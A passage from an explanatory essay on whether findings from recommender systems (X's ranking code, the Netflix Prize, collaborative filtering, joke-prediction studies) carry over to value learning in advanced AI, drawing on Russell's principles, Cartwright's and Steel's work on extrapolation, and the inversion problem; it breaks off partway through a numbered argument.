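# Whether lessons from recommender systems transfer to value learning in advanced AI

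## Recommender systems, value learning and the question of transfer

A recommender system is software that picks or ranks a few items out of many for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each. Recommenders choose the next video on YouTube, the songs in a streaming mix, the products on a shop's front page and the posts at the top of a social feed. They grew out of the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which predicted one person's response to an item from the responses of people who had made similar choices. They differ from search engines mainly in that they can work without a query, according to Stray, Halevy and colleagues in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024). This lets them show people news they have not heard about and so could not search for.

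Value learning is AI safety research that aims to get an AI system to infer from evidence what people care about and act on that, instead of having engineers write the goal by hand. Recommenders already do something that looks like part of this job when they infer what billions of people want from records of what those people did. Researchers disagree about whether much of that experience applies to an advanced AI that has to learn human values. They disagree partly about recommenders themselves and partly about what it takes for a finding to hold outside its original setting.

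### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

The For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter) is a good example to study because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the finished timeline back to the components that produce it, using the 2025 release of about 615,000 lines. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. It scores each post, filters out stale and unsafe ones, and mixes the rest with advertisements.

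The audit follows a single post along this path, a reply by an author with X's paid blue checkmark to a reader who does not follow that author. One of about 35 retrieval sources for posts outside the reader's network finds it. Hard-coded rules drop it if it is more than 48 hours old or if the reader has already seen it. Other services then attach information, such as the author's checkmark and a score for how closely the post matches the reader's interests. That score comes from grouping some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, a method similar to collaborative filtering. A ranking model called Navi uses the resulting record to estimate the probability of each of 15 kinds of engagement, the industry's word for recorded behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Under the default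 settings in the code, it then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again because the reader does not follow its author, which reduces the score to about 56 per cent of the original.

The weights matter as much as the model. The released code sets all 30 of them to zero and X does not publish the values it uses, so Bekavac and Mayer could establish which reactions the system predicts but not how it weights them. For the 2023 version, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Counting only likes and replies, A scores 0.185 and B about 0.114, so A ranks higher although the reader is half as likely to like it. If a reply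 had a weight of 1.0, the scores would be 0.06 and 0.101, and B would rank higher on the same predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* treats the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgement by the platform. When a feed serves someone badly, the predictions or the weights could be at fault.

X has since rebuilt the system. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that X released the newer code on 20 January 2026 and that a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, now replaces the features that engineers used to specify by hand. According to X's own overview of the code, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities.

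Other platforms differ in detail, but Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google or Spotify, describe a similar process across them. A fast, rough step cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower step scores those, and a final step often compares the top-scoring items with one another to keep the list varied. Many platforms also add signals unrelated to engagement, such as the credibility of a source. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary course of using a platform which people think correlates with value to the user, the company or someone else. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the intended goal. The definition does not specify how strong the correlation is or who receives the value.

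### Russell's three principles

The clearest statement of value learning comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a standard AI textbook. His book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles for beneficial machines, which a profile of him in Quanta Magazine sets out. In paraphrase:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
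2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

The worry behind them is that a goal written by hand always leaves something out. People asked what they want from a self-driving car will say that it should avoid collisions. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta that she has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had done what its programmers asked and stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

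Russell's alternative builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which he began developing in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, a numerical score for how well things are going, and the system works out which actions raise it. The inverse version starts from someone's actions and works out which reward function would explain them. This is difficult because the same action can have more than one explanation. When a robot in a Texas laboratory watched a person put a fork to the left of a plate, it could not tell from one demonstration whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. More demonstrations with the plate somewhere else could resolve the ambiguity.

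The second principle is there for safety, and a small game shows how it works. Robbie, a robot, could book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so the average is +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet first and let her stop the booking. If she knows what she wants, she will block it in the 40 per cent of cases where she would dislike it and allow the rest, which are worth +30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, against +10 for booking without asking. This advantage comes entirely from Robbie's uncertainty about what Harriet wants. Russell and his collaborators proved more generally that a robot does better by leaving the decision to the person unless it is certain what she would decide.

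Of Russell's three principles, a feed like X's fits only the third, because it learns from behaviour. Its objective is a weighted sum that the company fixed. The model's output reflects uncertainty about whether a reader will reply, but the score has no term for uncertainty about whether the reader would want to reply. Recommenders are therefore a test of only one part of Russell's proposal, at enormous scale and within a design he would reject. He also counts far more than clicks as behaviour, including demonstrations, corrections and Harriet's veto.

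Russell himself names two difficulties with that ingredient. Human behaviour is so far from rational that the preferences behind it may be very hard to reconstruct, and those preferences can change over a lifetime or with a mood.

### Behaviour, preference and value

A man might watch a crime series every night and wish he did not. The streaming service can log only his behaviour. Its records would show that he watched on ninety evenings and started most episodes within seconds of the previous one ending.

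A preference is what a person would choose between given options, but the word is ambiguous unless one says how the preference was identified, because different methods can give conflicting answers for the same person. Suppose a man is still watching a series at eleven at night, with the next episode already loading. His behaviour shows that he prefers watching to going to bed. In a survey on Sunday morning, he says he would prefer fewer crime shows. If he thought carefully about his sleep and why he watches, he might settle on two evenings a week, which would be his preference on reflection.

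His values are broader. Stray and colleagues borrow a definition from the field of value-sensitive design, in which values are what a person or group considers important in life. For advanced AI, it helps to add that people care about their values on reflection and across situations, including ones they have never faced. Perhaps this man cares about being rested and patient with his children. That would affect whether he should take a job with night shifts, a choice on which his viewing history contains no direct evidence.

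The Sunday survey is not necessarily more accurate than the log. The man may say he wants fewer crime shows because he believes that respectable people watch documentaries. But the example does show that a system can correctly predict what he watches on the ninety-first evening and still be wrong about nearly everything else. Inferring the mental state behind a behaviour, when the mental state is what matters, is known as the inversion problem. Russell also describes meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences may change. For example, the man might not mind liking crime shows but might strongly object to autoplay having caused him to like them.

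### When a finding carries over

External validity is the degree to which a finding about one system or setting holds for another. In *Comparative process tracing*, Federica Russo (2009) points out that people use the term both for inferences from a sample to the larger population it was drawn from and for inferences to populations or settings that nobody studied. A claim about advanced AI that rests on evidence from recommender systems is an inference of the second kind, which is usually harder.

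The World Bank blog post *I’ve been reading* reports that Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, in their guide to evidence-based policy, are dissatisfied with the orthodox advice to expect the same result wherever the new population is similar enough to the old one. An example from *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) shows why. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu fed young children and taught their mothers about diet. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall. Bangladesh copied the design. Six years later, Save the Children UK found malnutrition just as common inside the programme areas as outside them, even though caregivers inside knew more about feeding children.

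Cartwright's explanation starts from what she calls support factors, the other things that must be in place before a cause can have its effect. She writes the simplest case as

Y = a + bX + W

where Y is the outcome (a child's nutrition), X is the policy, a is a baseline and W stands for other causes that act independently. The term b stands for the support factors. An ideal randomised trial measures the average of b across the people in the study, multiplied by the change in X. If the result is positive, b was above zero on average for those people. The trial gives no information about b anywhere else.

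The planners in Bangladesh had thought about support factors, and they supplied food because they knew that lessons in diet are useless without it. But families often gave the child the project's food and passed the child's usual share to somebody else. Men did the shopping, and in many joint households a mother-in-law, not the mother, ran the women's domain. In Cartwright's reading, both countries may well share the principle that extra food plus an informed decision-maker improves a child's nutrition. But in Bangladesh the project's food was often not extra, and the mother was often not the decision-maker.

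Her point also implies that very different things can follow the same principle, and this may be the more useful part for the present question. Galileo could measure gravity with balls rolling down a slope, and Euler could use the same constant a century later for cannonballs. So the difference between a video feed and an AI running a laboratory is not by itself an objection to transfer. The fact that both "learn from human feedback" is weak evidence for transfer, since a click and a considered instruction might turn out to be as different as food that is extra and food that is not.

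Cartwright asks about surrounding conditions, while the philosopher Daniel Steel asks about the mechanism, the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. His book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) deals with extrapolation, which is carrying a causal claim from one context to another when one cannot assume that the two are alike. His main case is aflatoxin, a family of mould toxins that causes cancer in rats but does not seem to in mice. Trott recounts in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break the toxin down. The first phase is much the same in all three species, but in the second phase mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat is the better model for humans without giving people the toxin.

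Steel calls this comparative process tracing. Researchers learn the mechanism thoroughly where they can study it, then compare it with the target at the stages where a difference is most likely and would matter most. He designed the method to avoid what he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good model for people, one seems to need to know already how the toxin acts in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Comparing only those stages avoids the circle because it requires only partial knowledge of the target.

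It is less clear whether Steel's solution is available here. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed liver cancer, and the question was whether the food had caused the cancer. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes that sort of inference from predicting the effects of something nobody has yet tried in the target, and argues that Steel's method helps much less with prediction, at least when researchers rely on the quantitative data economists prefer. A claim about how well a future AI will learn values is a prediction of this kind. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls process tracing the best analysis of such inferences so far, but allows that some extrapolation may not need it.

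Khosrowi also distinguishes ways in which two cases can differ, using examples from schools. Smaller classes may help more where teachers are better, so the benefit will shrink in a district with weaker teachers. This is a difference in amount, which one can correct for. A factor may also have opposite effects in two places, as when extra tuition makes schooling more effective in one but less effective in another where classmates mock the children who need it. Or the causal path may not exist in the second place. These last two differences are more fundamental and harder to detect in advance, and correcting for amounts is pointless if either is present.

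In one respect, findings are easier to transfer to an AI system than to a Bangladeshi village, because the system's builders decide much of what goes into it. Russo mentions the American auctions of broadcasting licences in 1994. Experimenters tested several auction designs in the laboratory, and the chosen design performed as they expected when the government used it. When people build the target system, they can sometimes create the conditions that a finding depends on, but only if they know what those conditions are.

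Steel and Cartwright together supply a usable test. A finding carries over when the mechanism that produced it, and the conditions it needs, are present in the new case. Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, gives a formal version for policies. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and a complete set of support factors must be present for at least some individuals in the new one. A policy can meet these conditions and still do more harm than good overall, because the support factors need to be present for only some individuals.

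### Four candidate lessons

"Do the lessons of recommenders transfer?" is too coarse a question for this test, because recommenders have produced several findings and each rests on a mechanism of its own. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. Machines can predict human wants without sharing human biology.
2. Predicting behaviour misses what people value.
3. Particular remedies, such as asking people directly, work or fail.
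4. A system that learns from people also changes them.

The optimistic lesson is that a system can predict people's preferences without sharing their experiences. Navi ranks jokes, though it has no body and has never enjoyed a joke. It can do this statistically because people resemble one another and their own past selves, so enough records of past choices will reveal patterns that extend to the next choice. The method works only if those records are available and the next choice resembles the earlier ones.

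The crime-show example shows that a system can predict what people will do but miss what they value. This happens because the system uses behavior as a proxy for values. It requires little more than a system that learns from what people do and people whose actions differ from what they care about. The lesson about remedies covers three separate interventions, which are a survey, a "show me less of this" button and a change of weights. Each depends on its own conditions, such as users who bother to answer and a company willing to act on what they say.

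The last lesson concerns preference shift, in which a system's own actions change what a person wants. Quanta reported claims that YouTube's recommender, built to maximise viewing time, had been helping to radicalise its viewers, but Stray and colleagues judge that systematic studies of that question were too weakly designed to give good evidence. Interventions outside computing can also change the people they affect. Steel discusses an irrigation scheme in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice harvests a year instead of one. Everyone gained at first, but landowners then found that the tighter schedule favoured hired combine harvesters over hired hands. Wages fell, and the customs of feasts and bonuses by which the wealthy had kept labourers loyal declined. Steel calls such interventions structure-altering. An accurate account of the village before the scheme would have misled anyone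 who relied on it afterwards. If recommenders alter the people they learn from, logs of those people's past behaviour could mislead in the same way.

A single difference between recommenders and advanced AI can affect these lessons in opposite ways. The lesson about prediction depends on having enough records of human choices, a condition that would fail if an AI had very few in some domain. The lesson about missing values would still apply there and might well become more pressing.

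Those who doubt that the lessons transfer point to three differences: recommenders get plentiful feedback on nearly everything they show, they deal with small choices where a mistake does little harm, and they mostly pick the next item without planning over long periods. Others argue that recommenders are still the best large-scale test of value learning available. A 2019 essay by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made an earlier, related claim.

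## How well recommenders predict what people will choose

For more than twenty years, researchers have measured how well software with no human experience can predict what a person will like. Much of that software uses collaborative filtering. In *Eigentaste*, Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2001) applied this method to jokes because the criteria for humour are hard to write down. Their website, Jester, collected about 2.5 million ratings from 57,000 people. The researchers treated "each user and each joke as a black box", so their software used only the ratings, without sorting jokes into types or visitors into personalities.

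### From ratings to predictions

The simplest version, described in the university lecture *Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2025), compares items. It finds the items whose ratings rise and fall with those of the item in question, then averages the person's own ratings of those items, giving more weight to the more similar ones. For example, suppose Maya gave 4 stars to a film with a similarity of 0.8 to a western she hasn't seen, and 1 star to a film with a similarity of 0.4. Her predicted rating for the western is (0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 3 stars.

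Most people have rated very little of any catalogue, so two films often have few raters in common. In one dataset that Goldberg and colleagues describe, with 943 users and 1,682 films, 95.4 per cent of the table was blank. Matrix factorisation copes with the blanks by giving every person and every film a short list of numbers, called a vector, and predicting from how well the two vectors match:

predicted rating = overall mean + user offset + item offset + (user vector · item vector)

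The user offset corrects for people who rate harshly or generously, and the item offset for films that most people rate above or below average. In *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*, Bell and Koren remove these kinds of "global effects" from the data to make different ratings more comparable. The dot in the last term means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

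Say the overall mean is 3.5 stars, Maya marks a little harshly (−0.2) and people generally like the western (+0.4). Her vector is (1, −0.5) and the film's is (0.6, 0.8). Then

3.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 + (1 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.8) = 3.9

Without the last term, the prediction would be 3.7, so the match between Maya and the film adds 0.2. Only the last term can make the order of films on her list differ from anyone else's, because her offset raises or lowers all her predictions by the same amount.

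The software learns the numbers in the vectors without being given meanings for them. It starts with arbitrary numbers, predicts the ratings it already has and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reports that some of the resulting factors match recognisable qualities, such as quirkiness or depth of character development, while others are completely uninterpretable. A small number of factors can be enough. In the dataset of 943 users, 14 dimensions gave the best accuracy, and on Jester two dimensions accounted for half the variation in the ratings. Taste in films and jokes seems to vary along far fewer dimensions than there are films and jokes, and the method depends on this.

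The basic formula gives Maya a single vector, whatever order she watched things in. Current sequence models recompute the vector from her history. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) fits one such model to Netflix viewing. The model stores a vector for each title but none for users. A small neural network takes the titles a user has watched, in order, gives each a weight and combines them into a vector for that user's current tastes. If Maya watches a sports film tonight, sports series may score higher tomorrow. The model also predicts which title, if any, a user will watch on a given day, instead of predicting a rating. Although it had no genre labels, it placed the dating show *Love Is Blind* close to *Married at First Sight* and far from the action film *Faster*.

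### The Netflix Prize

The best-known contest in rating prediction is the Netflix Prize of 2006, which offered a million dollars to anyone who could cut the error of Netflix's own system, Cinematch, by 10 per cent. The error is the square root of the average squared miss, so one miss of two stars counts for more than two misses of one star. Colucci, Doshi and colleagues (2016) describe the years since 2006 as a period of great strides in the field. The scores in the first two columns below come from Leskovec and Ghashami's (2022) slides for a Stanford course. The third column, calculated from the second, gives the share of the variation in ratings that each method accounts for.

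| Prediction | Error in stars | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| The same average for everything | 1.1296 | 0% |
| Each user's average | 1.0651 | 11% |
| Each film's average | 1.0533 | 13% |
| Netflix's own system | 0.9514 | 29% |
| Basic collaborative filtering | 0.94 | 31% |
| The same with offsets and learned weights | 0.91 | 35% |
| Score needed for the grand prize | 0.8563 | 43% |

A team that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky won the competition in 2009. According to their article, the competition showed that matrix factorisation works better than the older method of comparing neighbouring items. The table shows that, after three years, predictions accurate enough to win still left more than half of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

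These scores call for some caution because people rate films they have chosen to watch, and Goldberg and colleagues warned that ratings of familiar items alone can give a highly biased picture of someone's taste. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) also argue, in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, that the field still misreads statistics and takes the methodological shortcuts that Xavier Amatriain complained about in 2011. A randomised experiment on a working platform is therefore better evidence than another small gain on an old dataset.

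### What recommendations add at Netflix

Zielnicki and colleagues report such an experiment in the June 2026 version of their study. Their data covered about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

Netflix shows thrillers to people who like thrillers, which makes it hard to tell whether a recommendation caused a viewing. If Maya watches a thriller from the top of her page, she might have searched for it anyway. The model therefore splits a title's appeal into the match between her vector and the title's, as in matrix factorisation, and a bonus for being on display, which varies with how prominent the spot is. The probability that she chooses a title is e^appeal divided by 1 plus the sum of e^appeal over all titles,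 where the 1 stands for watching nothing. With only two titles, of appeal 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 58 and 21 per cent, with 21 per cent for neither.

The researchers estimated the bonus by relying on the partly random way Netflix's recommender shows some titles, which it does to learn from the response. They assumed that, after accounting for everything the recommender had on record about a user and a title, the remaining differences in what people were shown were unrelated to their tastes.

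The experiment tested this assumption. For five weeks, in eight groups of about a million users each, Netflix showed more titles from one category, such as films, and fewer from the rest. When titles lose viewers because they are less visible, some of those viewers switch to something else and some watch nothing. The share that goes to each alternative is its diversion ratio. If some comedies lost 100 viewings and a drama gained 12 of them, the drama's ratio would be 0.12. The team fitted the model to the control group only and used it to predict the ratios in the other eight groups. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the observed ratios and explained 73 per cent of their variation. This was a more demanding test than the Netflix Prize because the model had to predict how people would respond to a change.

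After checking the model in this way, the researchers used it to simulate other recommenders. They estimated that engagement, meaning the probability that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 16 per cent if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12 per cent if it showed everyone the most popular titles and by 4 per cent if it went back to matrix factorisation.

Under random recommendations, users could still search and would still see their row of half-watched shows, so they would find much of what they wanted without help. The loss of only 16 per cent therefore does not mean that current recommendations are barely better than chance. Comparing the other two figures may be more informative. Personalisation as a whole is worth 12 per cent over a bestseller list. A plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation recovers two-thirds of that, and a better-tuned one might recover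 more. However, the researchers think their estimates are probably too low, because people would trust Netflix's recommendations less if they got worse. They also found that matrix factorisation would make viewing 37.5 per cent more concentrated on a few titles, by a standard economic index, so the newer system matches people with a wider range of titles.

People who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than average users who are not. The study attributes 51.3 per cent of this gap to selection, 41.9 per cent to targeting and 6.8 per cent to exposure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a documentary without a recommendation and 3 in 1,000 would with one. Among the users Netflix chooses to recommend it to, 16 in 1,000 would watch it without a recommendation and 30 in 1,000 watch it with one. The gap is 30 − 1 = 29 per 1,000.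 Selection accounts for 15 of this (16 − 1), because the chosen users were already more interested. Exposure accounts for 2 (3 − 1), the gain from recommending the title to average users. Targeting accounts for the remaining 12, the extra response to the recommendation among the chosen users.

About 93 per cent of the gap comes from matching titles to people, and very little comes from visibility alone. However, the model gives everyone the same bonus for a given title in a given spot, so a targeted user can respond more strongly only because of her existing tastes and the alternatives on offer. Selection and targeting are therefore two effects of the same estimated match. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. The least popular may appeal to too few people to target well.

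None of this shows that users are better off. Zielnicki and colleagues explicitly choose not to measure welfare, because people might watch more for reasons that have very different implications for it. Assessing the gap between engagement and value requires a different kind of evidence.

A recommender's predictions can also influence what people choose. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with over 1,000 users of MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but does not show them. The researchers took the 750 films with the highest predictions for each user and divided them at random into three groups. Users watched 1.2 per cent of the films that the site was prevented from recommending, about 1.4 per cent of those that the researchers only asked them about, and about 3 per cent of those that the site could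 recommend. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's prediction, though this is not the same as changing their tastes. Some of a recommender's apparent accuracy therefore comes from people taking its advice, so a log of what they watched after a recommendation will overstate how well the system would have predicted their choices without one.

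### Machines against friends, spouses and strangers

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that a recommender predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends and family did. The researchers had expected people to have many advantages over the recommender in judging jokes. According to *It's No Joke*, a web post that quotes Dina Gerdeman's Forbes article about the study, they used 33 jokes and recruited 75 pairs, including spouses and close friends. Of the participants, 71 per cent had known their partner for more than five years. The post reports that the algorithm picked the jokes people found funniest 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for humans. Valley News (2016) reports that the system drew on ratings from 454 people and needed a new person's reactions to only four jokes.

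Using a few ratings from the person whose taste it was predicting and a few hundred from others, the recommender predicted more accurately than people who had been married to that person for years. But the margin was four percentage points, and neither score was far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two jokes. The result is evidence that a machine can slightly exceed human insight into a friend's sense of humour, and that such insight is poorer than most people would expect.

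An older experiment had the opposite result. In *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, Sinha and Swearingen asked 19 people, mostly Berkeley students, to judge suggestions from three book or film recommenders and from three of their friends. Participants rated 85 per cent of the friends' suggestions as good, against 46 per cent of the systems'. The shares that were both good and new to the participant were 67 and 33 per cent.

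Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how much information the systems and the people had. Sinha and Swearingen had participants register with false email addresses so that no system could use past purchases or browsing, and one of the film sites asked for only one title before making suggestions. The friends had known the participants for years. They also had an easier task, since they could name any three books or films they felt sure of, except ones they had already discussed with the participant. In the joke study, people had to predict reactions to a fixed set of jokes chosen by someone else, so they could not limit themselves to predictions they felt sure of.

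The labels probably mattered too. Participants in the Berkeley study could see which suggestions came from friends, and several said they trusted those more. Yeomans and colleagues found that people were similarly reluctant to rely on the recommender even though it was more accurate, partly because people believe they understand how another person makes a recommendation. If a test tells people where a suggestion came from and asks whether they like it, their answers reflect this trust as well as the suggestion's accuracy.

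The friends' suggestions were right more often, but 11 of the 19 participants said in interviews afterwards that one of the online systems had given them the best set overall. The friends' suggestions mostly reminded people of interests they already had, while the systems suggested things they had never heard of, which can be more useful even when fewer of the suggestions are right.

The third comparison comes from *Who predicts better?* (Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues, 2008), which tested people against an online recommender. *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020) cites it as finding that even complete strangers could outperform the system for users with atypical profiles. This does not mean that strangers do better in general.

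Someone whose ratings resemble nobody else's has no similar users for the method to draw on, and vectors that fit most users will fit this person badly. Analytis and Hager (2023) measured how mainstream each user's taste was by its average correlation with everyone else's, and used this to predict how well different algorithms would serve that user. In the MovieLens data, the link between mainstream taste and performance was strong for a method that compares users directly (0.52) and weak for one form of matrix factorisation (0.12), so a better design may reduce the disadvantage. A stranger who reads that someone loves silent comedies and hates remakes can also form an idea of why, and that idea may point to a film that no similar user has rated.

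*Does Man Or Machine Better Curate The News?* describes a similar division at a German news site. In a Carnegie Mellon study, the algorithm's picks usually did better with readers than the editors' picks, though the editors did better in some situations. The researchers' explanation is that algorithms have detailed but potentially narrow information, while people have broad information that is hard to use at scale. That explanation also fits the results for the students' friends and the strangers on the film site reasonably well.

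### How people and machines generalise

Predictors with similar overall accuracy can generalize differently from known cases to new ones. Bourgin and colleagues looked for such differences by showing people between one and five songs from a hidden playlist and asking which other songs belonged to it. The options always included seven songs from the playlist, seven others of the same genre and seven from outside the genre. Forty-seven people did this task, and 40 did a version with lists of books.

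People guessed songs from the hidden playlist most often, songs of the same genre much less often, and songs from outside the genre much less often still. An item-based collaborative filter strongly favoured the songs on the playlist and, unlike people, gave little weight to others of the same genre. Matrix factorisation distinguished less between the three groups than people did.

The researchers also tested a Bayesian model from psychology, which treats each playlist, and optionally each genre, as a hypothesis about what the visible songs have in common. For example, two Nina Simone songs could both appear in a playlist of jazz singers and in a playlist of everything recorded in the 1960s. The model gives more weight to the smaller playlist, because a random draw from it is more likely to produce those two songs. It then sums over all the hypotheses, using these weights, to estimate the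 probability that a new song belongs with the visible ones. The model's predictions of how often people chose each group of items had a correlation of 0.99 with human behaviour for both music and books, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the two collaborative filters. Correlations between group averages tend to be high, so the pattern of errors is better evidence than the exact figures.

On a coarser measure, which balances missed items against wrong picks, the item-based filter and the Bayesian model matched people's selections about equally well (both scored 0.53 on music), so this measure alone would not distinguish them.

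In a second experiment, participants saw four lists of recommendations, each supposedly from a different friend. They chose the Bayesian model's list as the best most often, for both songs and books. When they rated items one at a time, they again preferred the Bayesian model's songs, but they preferred the item-based filter's books. Bourgin and colleagues suggest that the book data suited their model less well because each list included everything a user had rated, even books the user disliked, whereas the playlists had a theme.

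For value learning, how a system generalises probably matters more than its average score. A film service can test its predictions on the kinds of choices its users make every day. An AI that has to act on what people care about will meet cases unlike those it learned from, and two systems that score the same on familiar cases could behave differently on new ones.

### Where accuracy runs out

One limit on prediction is that the same person may rate the same film differently on different days. Goldberg and colleagues mention indigestion and a bad seat among the things that can corrupt a film rating. They also describe a model by Pennock and Horvitz in which each rating is the person's true rating plus random noise.

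Noise of this sort limits how accurate predictions can be. Suppose Maya's ratings of a film vary around her true opinion by 0.6 stars on the measure used in the Netflix Prize. A system that knew her true opinion exactly would still have an error of 0.6. A system that was wrong about her opinion by 0.6 would have an error of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, which is roughly the error of the Netflix Prize winner. Some of the error in predicting ratings therefore comes from noise rather than ignorance of people's tastes. It is hard to say how much without asking many people to rate the same things again. It may also be wrong to treat all the variation as noise, since someone's wish for a western can really be stronger on Friday than on Monday.

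New users pose a different problem, because the software has no information about their tastes. GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult* explains that for years MovieLens made people rate 15 films before it personalised anything, though its developers didn't know whether 15 was the right number. Jester started from ratings of 40 jokes by 80 friends and students, and a later version asked every new user to rate the same 10 jokes. Asking people for ratings instead of waiting for clicks at least lets researchers choose questions that distinguish between different tastes.

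New items lack viewing data, so a model that learns only from viewing has no vector for an unreleased film. Zielnicki and colleagues got round this by building vectors from the cast, the genre and, above all, labels that people had assigned to each title. The resulting model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the experiment's diversion ratios, against 73 per cent for the model that learned from viewing alone. The label-based model did better until the viewing-based model had data from around 30 per cent of the two million users. With only 1 per cent of the users, the viewing-based model did nearly 60 per cent worse than it did with all of them. Data on people's choices can eventually replace human descriptions of a film, but here that required hundreds of thousands of viewers and a fairly stable catalogue.

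### Modelling wants or borrowing human similarity

In the joke study, a recommender with no sense of humour was better than spouses at predicting people's taste in jokes. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a machine must share human biology to predict human wants. But the recommender's data came from 454 people who did have a sense of humour, so its predictions still depended indirectly on human biology.

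A collaborative model uses Maya's history to determine where she stands among other people, then predicts what she will like from their choices. If Netflix kept only her history, the model would have no way to tell which unwatched titles resemble those she liked. It could show her little beyond what is popular if her history were the only one missing. This reliance on other people's choices is especially clear in the Netflix model, which has no parameters for any individual and infers everyone's tastes from their histories using a common rule learned from two million people.

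Practitioners have rarely claimed more than this. The notebook page *Recommender Systems and Collaborative Filtering* (2019) observes that people who build recommenders seem uninterested in interpreting their factors or treating them as real, unlike many others who use factor models. Similarly, *How well can psychological science predict laughter?* reports that past behaviour was by far the best predictor of what would make someone laugh, and that psychological traits linked to humour improved predictions only marginally.

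All this suggests that recommenders rely on similarities between people, but they may still model something about those people. Friends also rely on similarity: Sinha and Swearingen describe asking a friend for a book as relying on shared taste, and a friend who thinks "she'll love this" is probably consulting his own reaction first. The important test is whether these similarities still predict choices when circumstances change. On Netflix they did, to a considerable extent, since a model fitted to one group of users predicted what others would choose instead when the display changed. However, those changes were no larger than the ones Netflix makes in routine tests, and every alternative was another title in the same catalogue. The results show that the model represents people's preferences among titles, as revealed by their behaviour, but not that it represents their reasons for watching.

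The evidence on generalisation supports the same conclusion. The Bayesian model closely reproduced the human pattern without any human experience, so a lack of experience need not be the reason collaborative filters generalise unlike people. The model used a better assumption about how people group things, which psychologists had worked out and programmers could write down. When machines fail to extend human preferences as humans would, the cause may therefore be a mistaken assumption that someone can correct.

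The optimistic lesson therefore applies to an advanced AI only where people have left evidence of what they want on similar enough questions. Text may supply some of that evidence where choices do not, which is one reason for interest in language models as predictors of preference. Evidence is scarcest for people with unusual tastes and for options that nobody has yet faced. In film recommendation, people with unusual tastes get poor suggestions, and engineers handle new films by asking people to watch and describe them. Evidence about a new way of organising a society is harder to get, because nobody can try it out and describe it beforehand.

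## Why predicting choices is not the same as knowing what people value

Netflix's researchers could predict what viewers would switch to when a title became harder to find, but they chose not to measure whether the viewing did anyone good. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) argues that better predictions of what people choose will not show whether those choices do them good, and that almost any system that learns from human behaviour has this problem. If this is right, it is the lesson from recommenders most likely to hold for an advanced AI.

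### The inversion problem

The main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. It reliably orders milk, and it orders samples of unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, so he used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. Although it predicts his eating well, it leaves him worse off, because he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to. Its makers gain nothing from this, because in the story they profit only if owners enjoy the pantry in the long run and buy another.

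The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. The designers' goal concerns a mental state. The pantry's job is to serve the owner's preferences, by which Kleinberg and Mullainathan mean what he would choose if he chose deliberately and consciously.
2. The data record only behaviour, such as what he ate.
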